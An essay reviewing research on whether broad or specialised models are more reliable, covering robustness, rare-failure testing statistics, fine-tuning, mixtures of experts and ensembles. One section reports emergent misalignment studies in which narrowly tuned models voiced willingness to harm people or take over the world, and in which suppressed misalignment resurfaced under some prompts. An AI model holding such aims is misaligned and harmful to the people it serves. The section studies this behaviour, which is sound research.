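Training a model on more varied data should make fewer inputs unfamiliar to it, and the best evidence that this works comes from images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images, with a standard network trained only on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%. On household objects photographed from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard network 32.6%.

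The gap was even wider on a set of especially difficult photographs, at 77.1% against 2.7%. That comparison is unfair, though, because the photographs were selected from those that a very similar ImageNet network got wrong.

CLIP differed from the specialist in several ways, including its use of captions. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately and found that the variety of the training images explained most of CLIP's advantage. So here breadth made a model more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

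In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024) found that pretraining helps when a model is given inputs unlike those in its fine-tuning data, but not when the fine-tuning data contain a misleading pattern, because the model learns the pattern anyway. Starting from a broadly trained model should therefore help a pneumonia detector cope with a new kind of scanner, but wouldn't stop it from learning which hospital has more pneumonia. A general model used without fine-tuning isn't trained on that hospital's data, so it can't learn that shortcut, although it may have learned others from the web.

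Broad training doesn't always win on unfamiliar inputs, either, as *Beyond IID* found for tables whose test rows came from a new group.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

To compare rare failures properly, researchers would have to give a general model and a specialized model the same inputs and count the severe errors. They have seldom done so on a useful scale, partly because it takes a very large number of inputs to measure how often a rare error occurs.

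A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand tests without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Rabanser and colleagues mention that US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

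Comparing two systems takes more. To tell failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each system needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Failure rates to tell apart | Tests per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

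*LiveMedBench*, with 2,756 cases, is large enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. The 100 hospital queries in the NYU trial of clinical tools are too few to reliably distinguish 10% from 20%. Both sets are far too small to show that one system fails once in a thousand cases and another twice.

Testing both systems on the same inputs can reduce the number of inputs needed to tell their failure rates apart. In the best case, the worse system fails on every input where the better one fails, plus an equal number of others. About 7,850 shared inputs would then be enough to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% one. If the two systems' failures are unrelated, using the same inputs barely reduces the number needed.

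Repeating the same inputs is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 78% of the variance in Sonnet's scores came from differences between tasks rather than between runs. At that ratio, five runs of one task provide about as much information on the overall success rate as single runs of 1.2 different tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues' 130 runs on τ-bench would amount to little more than 30 independent tests. That is enough to study consistency, which was their aim, but far too few to find a severe failure that affects one customer in a thousand.

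The grader's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a language model does the grading, catches every real failure and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Systems with true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would then appear to fail about 1.1% and 1.2% of the time, and telling them apart would take roughly 180,000 tests each. To remove the false flags, experts would have to recheck every flagged answer, and someone would still have to look for failures the grader missed.

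Testers can find failures faster by focusing on inputs they expect to cause trouble, such as rare diseases or notes from a new hospital. This shows how a system fails, but to estimate its overall failure rate, they also need to know how common those inputs are. That is easier to find out for one narrow job, whether a specialist or a general system does it. People can also inspect the simplest specialist systems directly. For example, someone can read KIRI's dictionary and correct a dangerous entry before the phrase appears in a patient's note.

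## Whether fine-tuning a general model makes it more reliable

Most comparisons between general and specialised systems use models that also differ in size, architecture and developer. A fine-tuned model shares all three with its base model (here, the model it was fine-tuned from, even if that was already a chat assistant). If the two perform differently, the extra training is the likely cause, so comparing them is the cleanest available test of specialisation.

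The comparison still has weaknesses. If the tuning data are poor, the fine-tuned model may do worse because of the data rather than its narrower focus. Tuning can also change which prompts and answer formats suit a model, so a test designed around one version can put the other at a disadvantage. A fine-tuned model that beats an old base model is of little use to a buyer who can get a newer general model that beats both. The comparison also does not test premise 1, because the fine-tuned model has had the same broad training as its base.

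### Robot failure detectors

Laboratories that train robots increasingly use vision-language models to judge which recorded attempts at a task succeeded. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested 13 models as judges of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Six were general models, and five were detectors that other teams had fine-tuned for this job. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a model labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, whatever the mix of failures and successes.

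The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and the best fine-tuned detector, Guardian, scored 0.63. The general models were often larger or newer, so comparing each detector with its own base model is more informative. Navasardyan and colleagues ran each detector and its base model with the same prompt and settings.

| Detector | Base model | Detector's balanced accuracy | Base model's balanced accuracy |
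|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five detectors scored below their base models, but the differences for Guardian and FailSense are negligible, and FailSense's base model already scored close to chance. The drops of 0.04 to 0.09 for the other three are more convincing.

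Guardian nearly tied with its base model overall because tuning made it much better on recordings like its developers' own and somewhat worse on everyone else's. Two of the 13 sources behind the overall averages came from Guardian's developers. On those two, Guardian averaged about 0.80, while its base model's average, inferred from the published averages, was about 0.57. On the other 11, Guardian averaged 0.596 and its base model 0.639.

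The published score for RoboFAC-7B shows how a test can hide such a problem. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set with 960 failures and 244 successes. A program that always answers "failure" would get 960 of the 1,204 right, or 79.7%. Navasardyan and colleagues gave RoboFAC-7B a balanced sample from the same source, with 30 failures and 30 successes. It labelled every failure correctly, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy was therefore

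(30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.53

Applying the same two rates to the published test set gives

(960 × 1 + 244 × 0.067) / 1,204 = 0.81

This is nearly the published figure, so a model could score about 80% while barely being able to tell failure from success. ViFailback's published test set was even more lopsided, so always answering "failure" would score 89% on it.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. A laboratory that used RoboFAC-7B to select training data would throw away nearly all its good recordings. Gemma-4-31B, a general model, tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, so using it would leave some failed attempts in the data.

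Changing the input improved accuracy without any tuning. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the part of the picture that would settle the outcome, then judge a version cropped to that part. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, a small gain, but one averaged over all 13 sources, not just familiar ones.

### Medical language

Medical fine-tuning has a better record, with exceptions. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models chose the right definition of a medical term from five options, and in the other, they judged whether a word in a clinical note was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand.

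| Task | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (95% interval) | UltraMedical (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Identifying jargon | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The two models score almost the same on definitions, and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun stopped telling them to act as a clinical assistant. The general model's lead is statistically clear on identifying jargon, where guessing scores 50%, and it held for every wording of the prompt.

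UltraMedical also had the higher ECE on both tasks because it was overconfident, as fine-tuned models often are. When only UltraMedical was wrong about jargon, its average preference for the wrong answer corresponds to a confidence of about 95%, compared with about 84% for the general model's equivalent errors.

In 367 of those 368 errors, UltraMedical classified an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. There is some reason to doubt the answer key, though. All the terms came from a collection in which experts had marked words that would be hard for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabelled a term as ordinary if software rated its medical definition as close to an everyday one. When UltraMedical classified such a term as jargon, its answer matched the experts' label but not the new one. The study also covers only one pair of models, and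 the researchers tried to train a better-controlled medical version but didn't produce a usable one.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that covers 61 models and 30 medical benchmarks. It ranks the models by win rate, a measure of how often each one beats the others. The table gives the win rates of six medical models and their base models on the tasks with checkable answers.

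| Medical model | Base model | Medical model's win rate | Base model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.376 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 |

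Five of the six medical models did better than their base models. The gains for the MedGemma models are the most convincing. AntAngelMed's gain is doubtful because another table in the same paper lists its score as 0.489 and its base model's as 0.487. Baichuan-M2 reasons step by step before answering and its base model doesn't, so medical training may not explain its gain. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 0.559, slightly above Baichuan-M2.

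The Baichuan models looked better on open-ended tasks, which other language models graded. Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.568, compared with 0.516 for its base model, and Baichuan-M2 had a win rate of 0.476, compared with 0.413 for the newer Qwen3 model.

The scoring method also affects how reliable a tuned model appears. Warner and colleagues noticed that medically tuned models were more likely to ignore instructions about the answer format, so they wrote a grader that accepts a correct answer in several forms. A stricter grader would have made medical tuning look worse, but it would be the right test for a hospital whose software accepts only one format.

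The results of Medmarks and the jargon study are compatible. Developers of medical models usually target the kind of questions found in medical benchmarks, and eight of the Medmarks benchmarks include public training examples. Deciding what a layperson would understand is a different skill, and knowing more medicine may not help with it.

### Forgetting and distorted features

The best-known harm from fine-tuning is forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites abilities the model already had. *Dynamic Expert Specialization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of tuning the same general model on six fields, including mathematics, code and law. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The table shows the results of tuning a separate copy of the model for each field.

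| Parameters trained | Average on the tuned tasks | Average on seven general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| All | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| Low-rank updates only | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| Only the experts most relevant to the field | 49.4 | 61.5 |

Full tuning gained an average of 17.4 points on the tuned tasks and lost an average of 3.6 on the general ones, but results varied widely within both groups. Accuracy at turning spoken-style requests into structured commands rose from 16.8% to 78.8%. The model could already write code fairly well, so it had less to gain from tuning on code, which left one coding test score unchanged at 42.1% and lowered the other from 44.6% to 42.2%.

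The largest general loss was in instruction following, which fell from 42.5 to 34.2. This can matter even to a user with only one task, because a product usually relies on instructions to specify the format of an answer or when the model should decline.

A fine-tuned model can perform worse at a task while still retaining the relevant knowledge. Keng and Sun adjusted how much each internal component of UltraMedical contributed directly to its answers, without changing the components themselves. This raised its accuracy at identifying jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half the gap with the general model. The two models also relied largely on the same components, which suggests that medical tuning had mainly changed how much each one contributed.

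Tuning can also distort pretrained features, the internal signals that a model learned from broad data. Ananya Kumar and colleagues analysed this effect in 2022, and a toy model shows how it works. Suppose that a model's output is

v × (a·x₁ + b·x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ describe the input, a and b are the pretrained features, v is the output layer, and a, b and v all start at 1. The new task requires an output of 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ happens to be zero in every tuning example. If the developer trains only v, it rises to 2 and the model is right on every possible input. If the developer trains everything, errors push v and a up equally until v × a = 2, with each at about 1.41. Nothing pushes b, because x₂ is always zero.

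The model is now perfect on the tuning data. But when x₂ isn't zero, it contributes 1.41x₂ to the output instead of 2x₂, which is 29% too little. Testing on held-back tuning data would never reveal this error. The effect might explain Guardian's losses on other teams' recordings, but nobody has tested this.

### Learning the format instead of the task

A model can also learn to answer one type of question without learning the ability the question is meant to test. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about what characters believe. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's correct answers. In one dataset, characters join and leave conversations, so some miss information that others heard.

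After fine-tuning, accuracy on two-option questions about these conversations rose from 27% to 91.5%, but accuracy on questions that asked for a list of the people who knew something in the same kind of conversation fell slightly, from 43% to 40.9%. A model that had learned to track who knows what should have improved at both. Guessing would get about half of the two-option questions right, so the starting score of 27% means the model had been systematically choosing the wrong option, and part of what it learned may have been to pick the other one.

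A second dataset has stories built from templates, with questions that range from what one character thinks to what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks. Before training, the model did worse on the deeper questions. After training on the three shallower levels, it got 73.3% of the shallowest questions right and 94.2% of the deepest, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam suspect that it had found a pattern in the templates that becomes more reliable as the nesting gets deeper. If so, the 94.2% doesn't show that the training generalised beyond the templates.

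### Remedies

Low-rank updates are a popular way to limit forgetting during fine-tuning. They leave the original weights unchanged and add a correction made from two thin matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction has 2 × 4,000 × 16, or 128,000, numbers, under 1% of the 16 million in the full matrix. In Li and colleagues' tests, the low-rank models forgot about as much as fully tuned ones (they scored 59.1 and 58.8, respectively, on the general benchmarks) and learned considerably less. Updating only the relevant experts worked better on both measures, so choosing which parameters to change seems to matter more than changing few of them.

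Mixing other material into the tuning data helps if it covers the ability the developer wants to keep. Sarangi and Salam trained one model only on the deepest belief questions, and its accuracy on the shallowest fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. Accuracy on the shallowest was 63.3% when the training data included all four levels. But varied data does not preserve general ability by itself. When Li and colleagues fully tuned one model on all six fields together, its general score fell to 55.5, below the 58.8 for copies tuned separately on each field. Their own method, which trains in stages and restricts each field's updates to that field's experts, kept the general score at 62.4.

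Averaging the weights of separately tuned models worked for text embeddings but not for Pan's small reward models. Sharifdeen and colleagues' work on CLIP gives some support for keeping a tuned model close to the original, though mainly for calibration.

### Misalignment after narrow tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour not obviously related to the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model's answers on unrelated subjects sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, though nothing of the kind appeared in the training data. They called this emergent misalignment. The rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions they had picked afterwards because they had elicited interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

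*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with 240 prompts. It compared a copy of each model tuned on insecure code with a copy tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from the effect of tuning in general. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest instruction-tuned ones, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs.

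*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and tuning methods. The choice of training data could explain the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after tuning on insecure code but a misalignment rate of about 42% after tuning on medical data. Insecure code may only weakly trigger misalignment in mid-sized models.

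Measurement is another source of disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that changing the judge or the threshold substantially changes the scores given to identical answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment varies across questions, so a short list can easily overstate or understate it.

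Claims that misalignment is easy to reverse also need care, because an apparent recovery can depend on the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning it on just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse the change and protect the model against a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

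Stopping the training early has better support. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found a point where the model had at least 90% of the task performance and wasn't significantly misaligned. In the other two, the figures were 75% and 87%. But some misalignment may remain even when it isn't statistically significant. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar limit to three remedies that developers use in practice. They reduce misalignment, but what remains can reappear in particular contexts, including some harmless ones.

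These experiments mostly used deliberately bad data. A hospital that tunes a model on correct diagnosis codes has much less reason to worry about this effect, but it still has some reason to check for weaker safeguards. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that harmless tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in ordinary, non-expert-based models.

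### When tuning is worth it

Tuning has helped most when the base model was poor at the task and the inputs in use resembled the tuning data. Guardian's results give a rough idea of how much resemblance is enough. Tuning gained it about 0.22 on its developers' own recordings and cost it about 0.04 on others. If p is the share of inputs that resemble the developers' recordings, tuning pays when

0.22p > 0.04(1 − p)

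which means when p is above about 16%. A laboratory that always uses the same robot and cameras would clear that easily. One that wants to judge recordings from many laboratories might not. The threshold will differ for other models, and it treats all errors as equally costly, so a laboratory that fears one kind of error should weight the gains and losses accordingly.

To find out whether fine-tuning has made a model more reliable, a user should run the tuned model, its base model and a current general model on the same inputs, each with the prompt that suits it best. At least some of those inputs should come from a source that supplied no tuning data, such as another hospital. The user should also calculate the score for always giving the most common answer, and measure accuracy separately for each type of answer. For RoboFAC-7B, either of these last two checks would have revealed the problem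 with only a few dozen recordings.

A narrow test won't detect changes elsewhere in the model's behaviour. To find those, the user can keep a fixed set of prompts from outside the task, covering instructions, refusals and ordinary conversation, and compare the model's answers before and after tuning. Some prompts should imitate the tuning data's style or setting, because they are more likely to reveal misalignment that early stopping or another remedy has suppressed. The user should repeat the whole comparison when a better general model comes out, since it may do the narrow task well enough without tuning.

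## Mixtures of experts and ensembles

A fine-tuned model is usually good at one job, so an organisation with many jobs needs either many models or a way to combine them. If developers could combine specialists without losing reliability, premise 3, that they can't cheaply remove the loss that comes with breadth, would be false. They can build the specialists into one model, take a vote among several models' outputs, or send each query to the model that suits it.

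The usual way to build them into one model is a mixture of experts (MoE). Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, note that every openly available model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard had this design.

### Routing step by step

Each layer of an ordinary ("dense") language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small router that chooses among them. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the standard procedure for a token with internal representation x:

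1. The router multiplies x by a table of learned weights to give each expert i a score, sᵢ.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The others do nothing for this token.
3. It turns the scores of the k chosen experts into weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the chosen experts only.
4. The layer outputs the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce: h = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

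If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, the top two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of these studies use, has 48 such layers with 128 experts in each, and k is 8. It has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token. The router selects experts separately at every layer and for every token, so no single expert produces a whole answer.

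This design should reduce negative transfer because it adds capacity with little extra computation per token, and because an error on a medical token adjusts only the experts that processed it. But all tasks share the router and the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, so tasks can still conflict there.

### What the experts specialise in

Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts divide up subjects. Some found experts that respond to particular fields, while others found that routing depends mostly on which word the token is. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen3-30B-A3B in finer detail by training a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's output into about a million features. Each feature responds to something fairly specific, such as the loop condition in a binary search. Because the layer's output is a weighted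 sum of the experts' outputs, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature.

More than half of the features had a single dominant expert. The table shows four experts from layer 30 and the share of their features that fit a theme.

| Theme | Share of this expert's features | Share of the other experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web code | 78.6% | 3.5% |
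| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

The experts specialise in subfields narrower than "code" or "mathematics", with some exceptions. One covers both algorithms and physical fitness, and 21 of the 128 deal mainly with the form of text, such as punctuation and document structure.

The division is also unequal. Computing takes 28 experts and mathematics and reasoning take 20, while art appears in the description of only one. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, although Qwen's developers haven't published the mix. If they are right, a niche task gets little dedicated capacity, the same problem as with the rare antibiotic questions in Dalla Riva's theory. The study covers only one model, and it used another language model, GPT-5.5, both to describe the features and to judge which theme they fit.

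In *PreMoE*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much mathematics, science and code share experts in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 256 experts per layer. They ranked the experts by how highly the router scored them in each field, then compared the rankings. The last column shows the overlap that random rankings would give.

| Experts compared in each layer | Shared between fields | Expected by chance |
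|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | 80–86% | 50% |
| Top 16 | 28–42% | 6% |
| Top 2 | 4–16% | 0.8% |

Each field therefore relies on a large group of shared experts and a few of its own. Even the top two experts overlap across fields more than chance would predict.

Accuracy in a field does depend on that field's own experts. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, removed from DeepSeek-R1 only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one field but not for the other two. Accuracy in that field fell by 7.6 points for code, 9.8 for mathematics and 11.8 for science. Accuracy in the other fields rose or fell by less than 2.5 points.

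*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) argued that a single expert per token is nearly enough. The older DeepSeekMoE normally uses six routed experts per token. Using only the highest-weighted one raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 5%. But a small average rise could hide much larger losses on a few difficult tokens.

### Removing half the experts

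If a field needs only some of the experts, a developer can delete the rest and get a smaller specialist without retraining. Pei and colleagues kept the 128 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 that were most useful for a given field. This halved the hardware the model needed and raised its throughput by 23%. The table shows the accuracy of each version.

| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | Coding | Science | Law | History |
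|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.1% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Half kept for mathematics | 58.5% | 59.1% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Half kept for coding | 66.4% | 40.9% | 27.7% | 27.1% |
| Half kept for science | 8.5% | 72.2% | 39.0% | 52.5% |
| Half kept for all three fields | 65.1% | 70.7% | 35.4% | 42.4% |

Each specialist nearly matched the full model in its own field, except the mathematics version, which slightly exceeded it, with 97.6% against 96.6% on a standard test. The specialists did much worse outside their fields, most of all the science version on coding.

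If the experts for other fields had been interfering with performance in a given field, removing them should have clearly improved it, but it didn't. This is some evidence that generality doesn't greatly reduce DeepSeek-R1's performance. It isn't conclusive, because deleting experts after training can't undo any harm caused by training on all the fields together.

Testing a model only in its target fields can miss losses in others. The version for all three fields averaged 76.0% on the six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks that Pei and colleagues used, slightly above the full model's 75.5%, but its accuracy on law fell by almost half. Adding examples from more fields when choosing the experts brought accuracy back to 66.7% on law but only to 52.5% on history.

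Cutting more experts gives a fairly direct measurement of how much breadth lowers scores when capacity is scarce. With 128 experts per layer, three specialists averaged 78.7% on three tests, one for each field, and a single model for all three fields averaged 77.7%. With 64, the specialists averaged 62.8% and the shared model 49.5%. The models in each comparison are the same size, so the gap reflects the effect of sharing, which grew from one point to about 13 as capacity shrank. This matches the pattern in Longpre and colleagues' language experiments.

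A specialist made this way can also lose accuracy abruptly as more experts are removed. Dong and colleagues chose which experts to keep by a different method. With 128 experts kept for medicine, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.7% on US medical licensing exam questions, compared with 92.7% for the full model. With 64, it scored 26.6%. The related model DeepSeek-V3 lost only three points from the same cut, so each model needs to be tested to find how many experts it can safely lose.

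Retraining makes the choice of experts less important. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) keeps eight experts per layer and then trains the smaller model to imitate the original. The paper reports that choosing the experts with text from a different field replaced about a quarter of them but changed final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points.

### Where routers choose badly

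A mixture of experts depends on its router's choices, and Yoon and colleagues found that these are least reliable where they matter most. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B's own correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the router's chosen set of experts with 32 alternative sets of the same size and recorded the probability of the actual next token under each set. They classified tokens as confident, ambiguous or fragile according to the average of these probabilities.

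| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token, router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the next token, best choice | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

Almost any set of experts works well enough on confident tokens. On fragile tokens, the router almost never chose the best set, which was 20 points better than the one it did choose. Three other models showed the same pattern.

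Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to how routers are trained. For each token, training measures the error only for the experts that the router selected, so it doesn't show whether other experts would have done better. Methods that spread tokens evenly among experts don't provide this information either.

The 20-point gap probably overstates what a better router could gain. The "best" set was chosen from 33 after the results were known, so some of its advantage will be luck. The alternatives were random variations on the router's choice, so that choice would tend to fall in the middle of the range. When the researchers retrained only the final layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, the model solved slightly more competition problems, but the gap on fragile tokens went from 19.2 points to 20.5. Better routing can therefore help a little, but how much more it could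 help is unclear.

Another approach is to make the experts less sensitive to bad routing. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, gave extra weight during training to the experts with the highest losses. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 66.25% to 67.67%. They also forced a smaller model to use its middle-ranked experts instead of its top ones. This raised the loss from 3.19 to 7.25 after ordinary training, and from 3.18 to 7.07 after the new method. The increase was 4.3% smaller with the new method, but the loss still more than doubled. Teng and colleagues didn't test rare fields, where weak experts would presumably do the most harm.

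### Calibration and robustness

Li and Wicker worked on the confidence of mixtures of experts. Their Bayesian router replaces each fixed set of scores with a probability distribution, so the choice of experts reflects uncertainty about which ones suit the token. They fine-tuned three models on OpenBookQA, the science quiz Wang and colleagues used to study overconfidence.

| Model | ECE, ordinary router | ECE, Bayesian router | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian |
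|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.252 | 0.015 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen | 0.127 | 0.014 | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.168 | 0.054 | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The improvement is large and requires about 1% more computation. The Bayesian router's uncertainty also helped to flag unfamiliar questions. In Granite, it distinguished OpenBookQA questions from those from other sources with an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary router. In Qwen, adding noise to the inputs changed the Bayesian router's choice of experts somewhat less than the ordinary router's.

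Li and Wicker conclude that standard routers tend to be overconfident, but their experiment doesn't show that the router causes the problem, since fine-tuning on familiar questions makes dense models overconfident too. Their main comparison also leaves out temperature scaling of the final answers, which might have achieved part of the same gain more simply. They tested models of at most 16 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar improvements in calibration with another Bayesian method, again on a small Qwen model.

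Sparse routing could also make a model fragile, because a tiny change to the input can swap one expert for another. In the earlier example, the third expert would replace the second as soon as its score rose from 0 to just above 1. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a router that makes this transition smooth. Perplexity was lower with the smooth router than with the standard one, both on clean text (34.4 against 35.5) and on deliberately altered text (42.9 against 44.2). The alterations raised perplexity by about a quarter with either router, so smoothing improved the model overall but did not make it cope better with altered text.

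Nobody yet knows whether a general model is more or less dependable when built as a mixture of experts than as a dense model. Settling this would require comparing the two with the same data and computation. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) makes that comparison for performance, but few studies do so for calibration and robustness, and the studies of routers above compare mixtures of experts only with each other.

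### Letting several models vote

An ensemble combines whole models instead of parts of one. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with "deep ensembles". They trained several copies of a network from different random starting values and averaged their predictions, which improved calibration and made the system less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The method works because networks that agree on ordinary inputs often disagree on strange ones, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments also showed.

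Few organisations can afford to train a large language model five times. Since 2023, a common substitute has been to sample several answers from one model and take the most frequent one. Another is to combine answers from different companies' models.

How much any of these gains depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Suppose N models have errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

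(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten models cut the variance to a tenth if ρ = 0, but if ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many models are added. Dividing N by the term in square brackets gives the effective number of independent models. The same calculation applies to repeated attempts by a single model. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. In that paper, prompting the model to use a different strategy for each attempt didn't lower the correlation.

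According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of voting among samples from one model also levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. Voting works best when wrong answers can differ widely, as in open-ended mathematics, because a right answer can then win with less than half of the votes.

Suppose three different models vote on questions with only two possible answers, and each model gets 10% of inputs wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Now suppose all three models get the same 6% of inputs wrong, and their errors on the remaining inputs are independent. To reach 10% overall, each model must err on about 4.3% of those remaining inputs. The majority is then wrong on the shared 6% plus another 0.5% of all inputs, for a total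 of about 6.5%.

| | Independent errors | 6% of inputs defeat all three |
|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Error rate when all three agree | 0.1% | 6.8% |

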